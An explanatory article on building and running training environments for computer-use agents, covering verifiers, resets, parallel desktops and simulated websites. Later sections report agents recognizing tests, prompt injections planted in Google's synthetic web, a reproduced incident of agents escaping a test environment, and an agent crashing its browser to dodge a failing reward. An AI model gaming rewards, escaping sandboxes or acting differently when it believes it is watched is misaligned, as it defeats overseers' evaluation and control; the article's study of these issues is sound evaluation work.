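# Computer-use and web-browsing environments for training language-model agents

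## What a computer-use training environment is

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface, as a person does. It receives a picture or a structured description of the screen and returns clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. It is usually a large language model, which developers first train on vast amounts of text, and now images, to predict what comes next, and then train further to act. Much of that further training happens in environments, which are sandboxed desktops, browsers and simulated websites where an agent can attempt a task, get a score and start over without touching a real person's account.

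Developers have agents operate software through the screen because much of it has no other usable interface. A program can skip the screen only where the software's owner offers an API, a set of commands meant for other programs. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* that legacy systems in finance and healthcare often have no API, and neither do many closed-source applications. The drawback of using the screen is that feedback is less clear than on a command line, which returns text and an exit code marking success or failure. After a click, the agent receives another image of the screen and has to work out from it whether the click did anything.

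Building these environments has become a business, and some start-ups specialize in it. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. That sum would cover environments for coding and other work as well as computer use.

### What the agent sees and what it can do

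An agent can receive a web page as a screenshot, a DOM (Document Object Model) tree or an accessibility tree, and *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) offers all three. The screenshot is a grid of coloured pixels. The DOM is the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page, including layout containers that visitors don't notice. The accessibility tree is a trimmed version of the DOM, like those used by screen readers for blind users. It keeps the elements that matter for the content and gives each one's role, text and properties. For example, a search button is a blue rectangle in the screenshot, several nested tags in the DOM, and a single line such as "button, Search, focusable" in the accessibility tree.

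The tree is compact and hard to misread, but it has no photographs, so an agent using it alone cannot see whether a flat has a decent kitchen. The screenshot shows what a person would see, but the agent has to click or tap accurately. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites AppAgent, an agent for smartphones, as a case where a model can pick the right button and still miss it by a small distance.

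Zhou and colleagues sort the agent's actions into three groups. The first acts on page elements (click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll), the second opens, closes and switches tabs, and the third moves between URLs. The agent specifies where to click by giving either screen coordinates or a number that the environment has assigned to the element. With numbers, the agent chooses among labeled elements instead of locating a point on the screen. Desktop environments add actions for handling windows, and some environments allow far fewer actions. The agent ends an attempt by declaring the task finished or giving an answer. If it does neither, the environment ends the attempt when the steps run out.

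### The environment, the task and the verifier

An example task is to book the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon for two guests, from 10 to 12 March, on a simulated lodging site. Barber and Denain describe a similar task, in which the agent looks for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on an Airbnb clone. Booking the flat as well makes the task longer and leaves a record in the site's database that a program can inspect afterwards.

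Zhou and colleagues define an environment by four components, $\mathcal{E} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$. The states $\mathcal{S}$ are all the conditions the software can be in. On the lodging site, a state comprises the listings with their prices and free dates, the existing bookings, the account the agent is using and the open page. The actions $\mathcal{A}$ are the clicks and keystrokes described above. The observations $\mathcal{O}$ are what the agent receives. They contain much less than the state, since the site may hold four hundred Lisbon flats while the screen shows twenty. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \rightarrow \mathcal{S}$ determines the next state from the current state and the action. For instance, pressing "Confirm" on a free flat adds a booking and removes the booked nights from the flat's calendar.

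Hu and colleagues use a fuller notation, the partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a rule for how observations arise from states, a reward and a limit on the number of steps. Partial observability matters in practice because the current screen may not show everything the agent needs. When the agent reaches the third page of results, it can no longer see a price from the first page, so its next action has to depend on the history of observations, not only the latest one.

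Zhou and colleagues call $\mathcal{T}$ deterministic, while Hu and colleagues call it often random, because of network delays and pages that load in pieces. Both can be right about the same site. The database responds to "Confirm" the same way every time, but a screenshot taken half a second later may or may not show the confirmation.

The definition should also include the starting data, because they determine the correct answer. If the task is to find the cheapest flat, the answer depends on the prices the builder loaded before the agent started, so changing one price may create a different task.

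A task consists of a goal in words and a reference outcome, which describes the state or answer that a correct attempt should produce. For the Lisbon request, the reference outcome is one new booking for a particular flat, with the right dates and number of guests. The verifier compares the result with the reference outcome and gives a verdict, from which training computes a number called the reward. The desktop environment OSWorld packages its tasks similarly. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a snapshot of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with its files and open windows, and a script that inspects the final state and returns a number.

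People in the field use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Barber and Denain found that some people use "environment" to mean a single software container with one task in it, while others use it to mean a whole collection. In older reinforcement learning terminology, the reward is part of the environment, and a task is just a particular starting state. For computer use, it is useful to separate the environment from the task because one spreadsheet clone can support hundreds of tasks. WebArena's annotators produced its 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates with different names and sites.

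### One attempt, from first screenshot to verdict

The attempt begins with the site in its starting state and the agent on the home page. The first observation is a screenshot with a search bar across the top. The agent clicks the destination field, types "Lisbon" and clicks the date field, which opens a calendar on the wrong month. The agent moves the calendar forward to March, clicks the 10th and then the 12th, sets the number of guests to two and presses "Search".

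After each of these actions, the environment changes state and sends a new observation. The results page lists flats of every size in the site's default order, so the agent filters for two bedrooms and sorts by price. It opens the first listing, checks the dates, presses "Reserve" and then "Confirm", and declares the task finished, which is its fourteenth action. The verifier then reads the site's database, finds the booking the task required, and returns a success. The record of observations and actions is called the trajectory.

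If the agent had clicked the 13th instead of the 12th and done everything else correctly, the confirmation page would look much the same, but the verdict would be a failure. The verdict would not show which of the fourteen actions was wrong. Hu and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty of training on such tasks, where the reward is usually 1 for completion and 0 otherwise, and attempts commonly take 50 to 200 steps.

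### Two ways of learning from attempts

The simpler method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect successful trajectories from people or other models and train the agent to produce the recorded action in each recorded situation. Even one clean recording of the Lisbon task is usable training data.

Imitation becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. If the agent errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, Hu and colleagues put the expected number of errors in the order of $H\epsilon$, but the worst-case damage in the order of $H^2\epsilon$, because an error can take the agent to a page that appears in no recording, where it hasn't learned what to do and makes further errors. With a 1 per cent error rate and 50 steps, these figures are 0.5 and 25. Recordings also become outdated as sites redesign their pages, and an agent trained on them copies the demonstrator's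 detours.

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own attempts. It tries the Lisbon booking many times, and the verifier grades each try. A training step then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. No one has to supply a recorded solution, and the agent can find a shorter route than any demonstrator took. During training, it also makes its own mistakes and sees the pages they lead to.

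The method needs many attempts at each task. Barber and Denain explain that common algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so there is nothing to learn if all of them succeed or all of them fail. Several of the people they interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With a 2 per cent success rate, 64 attempts contain at least one success about 73 per cent of the time. At 64 attempts per task, a single pass through 1,000 tasks would take 64,000 attempts, and training usually makes more than one pass.

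Those attempts also have to start from the same data. If the third attempt books the cheapest flat and the booking stays in the database, a different flat will be the cheapest one available in the fourth, so the two attempts can't be meaningfully compared. Developers can reset a simulated site to its starting data before every attempt, which they can't do with a real lodging company's site.

The two methods mix in practice, since successful attempts from reinforcement learning can serve as recordings for imitation. Imitation suits tasks where good trajectories are easy to get but a reliable verifier is hard to get. One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories trailing the leaders tend to favour imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

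### History: from Universe to OSWorld

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a platform where agents saw the screen as pixels and acted through a keyboard and mouse, as computer-use agents still do. It offered about a thousand environments, most of them Flash games. Only 100 of the 1,000 games came with a reward, which a small neural network obtained by reading the score off the screen. The web environments included 80 miniature browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email client. An early flight-booking environment used recordings of real sites so that agents would not book real flights. Reinforcement learning failed on some browser tasks because agents rarely succeeded by chance, but they could solve these tasks by learning from human demonstrations.

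*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) extended the recording idea. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real websites, while the researchers saved the web traffic to build an offline approximation of each site. Their agents learned a range of tasks, but the researchers concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

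A recording can only replay pages that somebody visited. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, instead built a working shop, with 1.18 million products from Amazon, 12,087 written instructions and its own search engine. The agent could do only two things, enter a search or choose a button. Its reward came from a formula:

$$r = t \cdot \frac{a + o + p}{A + O + 1}$$

The instruction specifies $A$ attributes and $O$ options, and the purchased product matches $a$ and $o$ of them. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $t$ reduces the reward if the agent buys the wrong kind of product. For example, if the instruction specifies a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker in black and blue for under $90, an agent that gets everything right except the colour earns three points out of four, or 0.75.

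Yao and colleagues trained agents with imitation and reinforcement learning and tested them on 500 instructions. A fixed rule (search for the instruction's text, buy the first result) succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time, an agent trained by imitation 29.1 per cent, and human experts 59.6 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised the average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but full successes fell to 28.7 per cent, a difference of two instructions. The agent took fewer steps, 4.8 on average instead of 9.4, and chose sizes and colours less carefully. The score used as the training reward gives partial credit, so it could rise while full successes fell.

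Zhou and colleagues followed in 2023 with WebArena, which runs complete, working sites: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content-management system, plus a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Their best agent, using GPT-4, completed 14.41 per cent of the tasks, against 78.24 per cent for people. The agent's score is historical and doesn't indicate how current models perform. In 2024, OSWorld, by Xie and colleagues, went beyond the browser to whole operating systems, with 369 tasks. Tasks in its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), are much longer. They take over 250 agent steps on average, up from under 30 in the first version, and most now span at least two applications or services. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* puts the median time for a person at about 1.6 hours.

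### Starting from a capable model

In 2016 OpenAI described the standard method as starting agents from scratch and letting them "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". That many random trials would almost certainly never complete the Lisbon booking. If an agent has a one-in-twenty chance of picking an acceptable action at each of the fourteen steps, it will succeed about once in $20^{14}$, or $1.6 \times 10^{18}$, attempts. A model that already gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will succeed in about 23 per cent of attempts, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes and failures to compare.

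OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a model with its own virtual computer, on which it can use a visual browser, a text-only browser, a command-line terminal and APIs. Three of the people who built it explained the training in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Edward Sun said that the team gave the model all these tools and hard tasks that required them, and rewarded correct and efficient completion, without telling it which tool to use when. Casey Chu added that before reinforcement learning, "the model has to be good enough to have a basic completion of tasks." Getting it to read and reason about a page that well had taken two or perhaps three years. Isa Fulford called date picking "just the hardest task", so the calendar in the Lisbon example would still have given the model trouble.

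The computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2". When the hosts asked what had changed since the first World of Bits, Chu said scale, and guessed at a 100,000-fold increase in computing power. His guess combines the initial training on text and images with the later reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much each contributed. The speakers were imprecise about other figures too. Chu spoke of maybe thousands of virtual machines in training, and Sun of hundreds of thousands.

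The WebShop experiments, though much smaller, give better evidence on the starting point. When Yao and colleagues removed language pretraining from the part of their imitation agent that chooses buttons, its success rate fell by nearly two-thirds. When they kept the pretraining but skipped imitation and went straight to reinforcement learning, the agent did worse than the fixed rule. So in 2022 an agent needed a pretrained language model, but pretraining alone was not enough preparation for reinforcement learning. According to Chu, training in 2025 still built basic competence before reinforcement learning, but models had far more of it by the time reinforcement learning began.

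### Benchmarks and training environments

A training environment uses an agent's results to update its weights, whereas a benchmark only measures the agent. The same software can do both. OpenAI presented Universe as a platform for both "measuring and training", and OSWorld's checking script returns a number that reinforcement learning can use as a reward. Commercial demand is mostly for training. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber those for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

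Training and testing must use different tasks. An agent trained on the Lisbon booking may remember which flat was cheapest, in which case its score on that booking is weak evidence of how it would handle one in Porto. Yao and colleagues reserved 10,587 instructions for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* likewise tests only on OSWorld tasks that were not used to produce its training trajectories.

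Good results on such a split are evidence that the agent has learned the site, but they leave open whether it could use another one. The WebShop instructions were divided at random, so the test products come from the same categories and the same shop as the training products. A random split of WebArena's tasks would leave many of them with a near-duplicate in the other set, since each template produced 3.3 tasks on average.

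## Running the machines, browsers and network

When the agent presses "Confirm" on the Lisbon lodging site, the click involves five layers of software: a virtual machine or container, the operating system and browser running inside it, an application server, and a database. The browser sends the request across a network to the application server, which applies the site's rules and writes the booking into the database. Each layer keeps its own data, so developers have to reset all five before the next attempt can start from the same point.

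### Resetting each layer

| Layer | What it keeps | Usual reset | What an incomplete reset leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine or container | Files, running programs | Restore a snapshot, or delete the container and start a new one | Downloads, temporary files |
| Operating system and browser | Open windows, clipboard, cookies, history | Load a new browser profile or the machine's snapshot | Logins, address suggestions, old copies of pages |
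| Application server | Carts, login sessions, jobs in a queue | Restart the server or open a new session | A half-full cart, a late email |
| Database | Listings, prices, bookings | Load a fresh copy of the starting data | Bookings, edited prices |
| Network | Open connections, effects on outside services | Close connections and answer all requests locally | Changes on real sites, which developers cannot undo |

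A container gives a program its own files and network connection but shares the kernel, the core of the host's operating system, with other containers. It starts faster and uses fewer resources than a virtual machine, but isolates programs less strongly. The Lisbon booking needs only a browser, while a task that moves between a spreadsheet, a mail program and the file system needs something close to a full machine.

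A snapshot records the machine's disk at one moment and can record its memory too. If it records only the disk, the machine has to boot and open its programs before every attempt. Including the memory lets the machine resume with the same windows open, as OSWorld's tasks require. Many machines can share one read-only copy of the disk and write their changes to separate layers on top of it, so resetting a machine only requires discarding its layer. A machine that resumes with last month's date may reject a newer security certificate as not yet valid, but if the date is corrected, dates in a task, such as 10 to 12 March, may already have passed.

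The simplest way to reset the database is to replace it with a fresh copy. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds mobile apps as small web applications, one for each training task, with a local database in place of calls to outside services. A small database like this can be replaced quickly. Copying a shop with WebShop's 1.18 million products takes longer, but the agent cannot edit the catalogue, so all attempts can share one copy of it and only the carts and orders need a fresh copy.

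Developers can also avoid copying by scoping state to a session. The server labels each change with the identifier of the attempt that made it, and shows each agent only the starting data and that agent's own changes. Developers can then reset the environment by assigning a new identifier, and one server can handle hundreds of attempts at once. The method fails if developers forget to label even one kind of record. For example, if they label bookings but not the flats' calendars, once one agent books the cheapest flat, the other agents will find it unavailable.

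Data left over from one attempt can make the reward for the next too high or too low. Suppose that one attempt books the right flat and the booking survives the reset. If the agent in the next attempt declares the task finished on the home page, the verifier finds a booking with the right flat, dates and guests, and the agent earns the full reward without searching or booking. If the agent does search, it finds the right flat taken, books another and fails. Browser history left over from a successful attempt can also make the address bar suggest the right flat's page, and training then rewards the agent for following suggestions instead of comparing prices.

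Running the verifier before the agent acts is an easy way to check the reset. If the task requires a change, the verifier should return a failure at this point, and a success means the reset missed something. Parallel attempts need a further check, because resetting a shared database for one attempt can delete a booking that another has just made.

Two attempts can get different pages even after a complete reset. A site may choose its recommended listings at random, or put two equally priced flats in either order. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues) avoids this by making its replicas of 11 widely used websites deterministic, so that the same actions from the same start lead to the same result.

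### Running thousands of desktops in parallel

If each of the 64,000 attempts in a pass through 1,000 tasks lasts ten minutes, the pass takes about 444 days on one machine and just under 11 hours on 1,000 machines. Developers therefore run attempts in parallel, which exposes weaknesses that never appear on a single machine.

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ComputerRL*, ran into several problems when they tried to scale up OSWorld. The virtual machines used a lot of processor time and froze when many ran together. Heavy traffic made connections fail, and some machines lost their network addresses. OSWorld also had no built-in way to spread its virtual machines over several computers.

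Lai and colleagues put slimmed-down Ubuntu Linux machines inside Docker containers, which lowered the processor load of each desktop and reduced the network problems. They then joined many host computers into a cluster, with one central system assigning desktops to hosts, and added a web page for monitoring the desktops and agents. A standard interface hides the hardware from the rest of the training system, so a desktop can run on any host. They report that the cluster runs several thousand desktops at once.

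Adding desktops does not help if the training system spends its time waiting. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* identifies the long tail of slow attempts as one cause. Most attempts end quickly, but in a few the agent wanders through menus until it runs out of steps. If the system updates the model only after a whole batch has finished, the other machines wait for the slowest attempt. If 63 attempts in a batch of 64 last five minutes and one lasts 25, the machines are in use for 340 of the 1,600 available machine-minutes, or 21 per cent. The graphics processors that run the model also sit idle for much of that time, and they usually cost far more than the machines that run the desktops.

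Lai and colleagues avoid the wait by running collection and training on separate hardware. The training side takes trajectories as they arrive and adjusts each batch's size to the number available. However, a slow attempt may arrive after several updates, with actions chosen by an older version of the model. They keep the gap between model versions small by limiting how many trajectories the system stores and by synchronizing trajectories after every update.

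Amazon AGI Lab lists two other approaches that researchers are exploring. A system can form batches in a way that accounts for the few attempts that take much longer than the rest, or it can pause a long attempt, update the model and let the attempt continue. A paused attempt still occupies a machine, because the desktop has to keep its exact state while it waits.

A strict time limit would be simpler than either, but it would cut off long tasks more often than short ones. A limit that suits the Lisbon booking would remove most of OSWorld 2.0's tasks from training, because they take much longer.

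### Crashes and failures

Amazon AGI Lab expects that some environments will crash, some attempts will time out and some pages will hang. It says a training system must decide, among other things, when to mark an attempt as invalid and when to mark it as failed. It does not state a rule, but most of one can be worked out from how a wrong mark would affect training.

Suppose the agent makes all fourteen choices in the Lisbon booking correctly, but the server crashes when the agent presses "Confirm". The verifier then finds no booking. If the system records a failure, training makes all fourteen correct choices less likely. Marking the attempt invalid instead excludes it from the comparison, and the system can run it again from a fresh start.

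Recording crashes as failures also penalizes long tasks. With a 0.2 per cent chance of a crash at each step, about 10 per cent of 50-step attempts crash, but about 33 per cent of 200-step attempts do. The agent would look much worse at long tasks than it is, and training would discourage long routes even where the task requires one. The published success rate would also be lower. An agent that completes 60 per cent of its tasks on working machines would score 54 per cent if one attempt in ten crashed.

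Marking every crash as invalid creates a different problem, because the agent can cause crashes itself. If it opens tabs until the browser runs out of memory, it gets an invalid mark instead of a zero. An agent that is about to fail would then do better by crashing the browser, and training could reinforce that. So an attempt should be marked invalid if a host loses power or a database does not start, but failed if the agent's own actions exhaust the machine's resources. A hanging page is harder to classify, because live pages hang too and a competent agent should learn to reload them.

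If the system retries failed attempts but keeps every success, the measured success rate rises even if the agent has not improved. The decision to retry therefore has to depend on evidence of a machine fault, not on the verifier's result.

### Programmatic calls alongside clicks

Each interface action requires a screenshot, a decision by the model and a wait for the screen to change, so an attempt with fewer actions uses a desktop for less time. Lai and colleagues shorten attempts by letting the agent mix clicks and keystrokes with programmatic calls. In a spreadsheet, one call might highlight every value above a limit, which could otherwise take many clicks.

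A language model writes most of these calls. It reads example tasks for an application, lists the functions they need and compares the list with the calls that already exist. Then it writes code for the missing ones and tests whether each call runs without errors and returns correct results for a range of inputs. If a call fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.

Lai and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on OSWorld tasks with and without the calls. It completed 11.2 per cent of the tasks with the interface alone and 26.2 per cent with the interface and the calls. The largest gain in percentage points was in professional software, where success rose from 14.3 to 41.6 per cent. In office applications, it rose from 6.2 to 27.9 per cent. In tasks that span several applications, it rose only from 7.5 to 10.8 per cent, perhaps because a call written for one program does little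 to coordinate it with another.

The result shows how much an agent's score can depend on the actions its environment permits. Scores for agents with special calls are not comparable with scores for agents that only click, even if both ran on OSWorld. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the calls may add less to the score of a model that clicks more accurately.

### The saving over real applications

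Agents can instead train on the real application. Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches using mini-apps, small applications that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The live versions require a logged-in user and depend on remote servers, which outside researchers cannot reset. They trained one agent on the live mini-apps and others on web reconstructions of them.

A single interaction took 4.81 seconds on the live apps and 0.42 seconds on the reconstructions, which were more than ten times as fast. Cao and colleagues estimate that effective reinforcement learning needs one to ten million interactions. Running one million interactions one after another would take 56 days on a live app and five days on a reconstruction.

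The saving is much smaller for a whole attempt, which took 13.6 minutes on the live apps and 6.1 minutes on the reconstructions, so training ran a little over twice as fast. These times include the model's computation and other overheads, which a faster app does not remove.

Cao and colleagues put the financial saving at over $28,000 per epoch, meaning one pass through about 1,000 environments with 12 attempts in each. Their calculation assumes a rented phone at 17 US cents a minute and a model judge at half a cent for each attempt:

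$$12{,}000 \times (13.63 \times 0.17 + 0.005) \approx 27{,}870 \text{ dollars}$$

This is slightly below their published total. The judge accounts for only 60 dollars of it, and phone rental for the rest. For the reconstructions, they price the machines at zero, which is reasonable for a laboratory with idle computers, but anyone who rents servers would save less. Building the reconstructions had a one-time cost of about 302 dollars for 1,118 applications.

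The 13.6-minute figure is also ambiguous. Cao and colleagues say elsewhere that one training step takes 13.6 minutes and costs 240 dollars. At their prices, 96 attempts of 13.6 minutes each would cost about 223 dollars, close to the 240 dollars, so the figure may be the time a batch of about 96 attempts takes in parallel. In that case, part of the rent is for phones that have finished and are waiting for the slowest attempt.

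### A real address inside a closed network

The simplest way to serve reconstructed sites to an agent is to host them all at a test address. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, a post from November 2026, explains why the Chrome security team decided against this. The team works on auto browse, a mode in which an agent uses Chrome on a person's behalf, and built a synthetic version of the web to test the agent in. Google mentions both training and evaluating agents, but most of the post is about evaluation.

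People rarely give an agent an exact address. In Google's example, a user asks for the latest episode of a podcast from their YouTube account, and the model works out that it should go to YouTube. If the only copy of YouTube is at an address containing the words "fake", "sandbox" and "evals", the agent won't go there unless the instruction includes that address. Google found that instructions of this kind easily led models to suspect they were being tested.

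In the Mirror Dimension, the agent goes to YouTube's normal address instead, and the request proceeds as follows:

1. The agent enters the address in a headless copy of Chrome, meaning one that runs without a visible window. Chrome runs inside gVisor, a sandbox that stands between a program and the host's kernel.
2. The sandbox captures the connection before it reaches the public internet or an outside DNS server, which would translate the site's name into a numerical address.
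3. The sandbox passes the connection to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the real site.
4. The proxy sends back a page from the generated version of the site, and Chrome displays it under YouTube's normal address.

Chrome would normally block step 4. On an encrypted connection, a website presents a certificate that ties its name to a cryptographic key. The browser accepts the certificate only if a chain of signatures links it to a certificate authority the browser trusts. A proxy impersonating YouTube has no such certificate, so Chrome would treat it like an attacker intercepting the user's traffic. An unencrypted connection would avoid the certificate error but produce a "Not Secure" warning, which is also a sign that something is unusual.

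Google therefore created its own certificate authority and set the sandboxed Chrome to trust it. When the agent requests a site, the proxy creates a certificate for that site's name that chains back to this authority. Chrome's usual checks then pass without a warning. An attacker on the network could not do the same to an ordinary user, because installing a trusted authority requires administrative control of the user's device.

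Using real addresses makes the network barrier more important. If a request to a made-up address escaped from the sandbox, it would probably lead nowhere, but a request to a real shop could place a real order. The design guards against this by capturing connections outside the browser, whatever address the agent chooses. The barrier might still fail against an agent trying to escape. According to Infobae's *Qué es la “dimensión espejo” de Google* (2026), Google says that the agents in these tests have no cyber capabilities.

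### Building sites that behave like real ones

A realistic web address does not help if the site is unfinished. Google reports that agents often notice when a site is static or incomplete and infer that they are in a test. Signs include a shopping cart that empties between pages and a button that does nothing. Unfinished sites also make training less effective, according to Amazon AGI Lab, because an agent trained on buttons that don't work learns one narrow route through a task and then fails on a live site.

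Writing hundreds of working sites by hand would take too long, so Google uses three kinds of agents to build them. A person describes the journeys the tested agent should be able to make, such as finding a product and paying for it with a coupon. The research agent turns this description into a specification. For a shop, the specification might include catalogue filters, a cart that keeps its contents, a check on coupon codes and a checkout with several stages. The research agent also plans the site's structure and generates sample images of its interface. It settles what the site must remember and how it must respond before anyone writes code, which helps keep the site from being just a static page.

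The builder agent writes the code for the pages and the links between them. Critic agents then click through the site in a real browser, type into it and take screenshots. They check whether forms reject invalid entries, whether the browser records errors, whether the accessibility tree describes each element correctly and whether pages fit different screen sizes. They report faults to the builder and test again after each repair. In Google's demonstration, one repair introduces a new fault, which a later round of testing has to catch.

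The checks Google lists cover function and layout, which are easier to test than whether the content is plausible. A lodging site could pass all of them with only twelve flats in Lisbon, round prices and reviews that all sound alike. An experienced visitor would find that odd, and a language model trained on many real listings might also detect that it is unusual.

The test setup can also leave traces that reveal the test to the model. The team uses the Mirror Dimension to plant prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to divert the agent. It first selected each attack with an extra parameter in the page's address, but the news site Mediasat reports that models often noticed the parameter and realized they were in a test. The team then moved the attack's identifier into a request header, a part of the message to the server that does not appear in the address. The server reads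 the header and inserts the attack into the page.

### Does recognizing a test change behaviour?

Google's experience shows that models notice artificial addresses and unfinished pages. Google doesn't report how often models recognized a test before and after these changes, or how differently they acted when they did, so it is unclear how much this matters. A direct test would give the same agent the same task and page at an artificial address and at a normal one, and compare what it does.

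*WARP*, by Li, Chew and colleagues, provides some of the missing measurements, using 4,608 trajectories from six leading models on four prompt-injection benchmarks. When asked what a trajectory was for, the models identified more than half on every benchmark as evaluations. A direct question may invite that answer, so the models' spontaneous remarks are better evidence. On three of the four benchmarks, models mentioned without being asked that the task might be a test.

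They also tested the effect on one of the benchmarks, DoomArena, by adding an explicit statement that the task was an evaluation. The attacks' success rate fell by 10.9 percentage points. An unrelated statement of the same length produced no such fall, so the extra text alone cannot explain the difference. This suggests that a recognizable benchmark makes an agent look safer than it is. However, an explicit statement is a much stronger cue than an odd address, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the cues that Google removed.

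Li and colleagues then built a benchmark with more realistic tasks, on which attacks succeeded 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.3 per cent on the original DoomArena. Models recognized the new benchmark as a test less often than they did a version without the realistic rewriting. But it was also designed to be harder, so better attacks, rather than lower recognition, could explain most of the gap in success rates.

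Agents that believe they are being tested do not always become more careful. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced an incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment. Some agents in the reproduction became bolder when they believed their task was a test, though the researchers do not consider this the main cause of the behavior they observed.

An agent trained in a sandbox could learn to behave differently there than on the live web. If the Lisbon site is obviously fake, confirming a booking without asking the user does no harm, and the agent earns the same reward whether or not it treats the money as real. Training on such a site would reinforce quick confirmation, and developers could not tell from the reward whether the agent would do the same with a real credit card. Li and colleagues tested finished models, so their experiment does not show how often training produces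 this difference. They recommend that evaluators routinely report how often models recognize a test, and developers could measure the same rate in their training environments.

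## How simulated websites are built

A simulated website, such as a lodging site, needs pages, rules that decide what each click does, and data for those rules to act on. Developers can write these by hand, record a real site and replay the recording, or use a coding agent, which is a language model that writes, runs and debugs software. The agent can imitate a particular site or build a new one from a description.

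| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How builders check it | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building by hand | Developers' time, existing software | A few complete sites | People test the site and write the checks for each task | Too few sites |
| Recording and replaying | Network traffic from a visit to a real site | The pages loaded during that visit | An agent repeats the task with the network cut off | Unvisited pages, actions that save changes |
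| Cloning with a coding agent | Screenshots of one real site | A working imitation with its own database | The coding agent operates it in a browser, and people inspect a sample | Rules that screenshots don't show, video, server set-up |
| Generating from a specification | A description, sometimes with tasks or a design image | A synthetic site with no single original | Automated tests, and agents that click through the pages | Whatever the specification leaves out |

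### Building by hand

Zhou and colleagues built WebArena's sites this way. It gives developers the most control, because they decide what every button does and can compare the result with software they know, but it takes a lot of work. In *INFINITEWEB*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that OSWorld's 369 tasks took about 1,800 person-hours, or nearly five hours per task. That figure doesn't include writing the applications, because OSWorld runs existing desktop programs.

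Simulated sites are expensive to build by hand, so hand-built collections stay small. WebArena has 812 tasks but only a handful of sites, so an agent that trains there sees the same checkout page thousands of times. It may learn where that shop puts its buttons but little about shops in general. Hand-building makes more sense when a buyer wants one particular site and will use it for hundreds of tasks.

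### Recording and replaying real pages

World of Bits replayed recorded web traffic in 2017. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea at Apple on a much larger scale. The system saves every request the browser sends during a visit and the site's response. During training, it answers the browser from this cache without contacting the real site.

The hard part is matching each new request to a saved one. When an agent searches for flats in Lisbon, the browser sends the destination and dates, but often also the current time and a session token, which identifies the visit. The time and token will be different on replay, so an exact-match search fails even though the right page is in the cache.

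Kar and colleagues automatically build cached copies of websites that agents can use offline. An agent first performs a task on the real site while the system records the traffic. The system then replays the session, collects the requests that have no match in the recording, and compares them with similar recorded requests to see which parts changed. It writes rules for that site telling the cache to ignore those parts. It also makes up replies to requests that don't affect the task, such as those that report visitor statistics. Finally, an agent has to complete the task with the network cut off. Starting from a pool of tasks on 146,000 websites, they kept 15,600 cached environments and tasks.

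The last test shows that the cache holds everything the task needs, but it also removes tasks the agent could not do for other reasons. The remaining tasks will therefore be skewed towards those a model of that strength can already do.

Cached pages contain real text, photographs and layouts, which are hard to invent convincingly. But they do not include the site's server or any pages that nobody visited during recording. If an agent presses "Confirm" to book a flat, the cache may return a recorded confirmation page, but no booking is made and the flat remains available. Kar and colleagues describe cached sites as a "narrow and partial view" of live ones.

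How much of a task a recorded website can reproduce depends on the task. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,800 successful attempts on generated sites and found that most steps were navigating, reading, scrolling or typing, and only a few changed stored data. A recording can therefore reproduce most of the steps in a typical attempt, and may reproduce all of them for a question such as "What is the cleaning fee?" For a booking, it can't reproduce the step that saves the booking, which is the one the verifier would check.

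Kar and colleagues add generated sites for tasks that involve saving changes. *MintAct* (2026), a later project, uses both of their collections, but all 10,000 of its web tasks for reinforcement learning come from the generated sites.

### Cloning a site from screenshots

A coding agent can supply the missing server by writing a new one. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for this. Their system, VeriEnv, starts from screenshots of a real site. The coding agent writes the site's code, fills a database, and writes scripts to start and reset the site, along with a small Python library that other programs can use to read the data. It then tests the clone in a browser and fixes the faults it finds. Building a site and generating about 50 tasks for it took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60.

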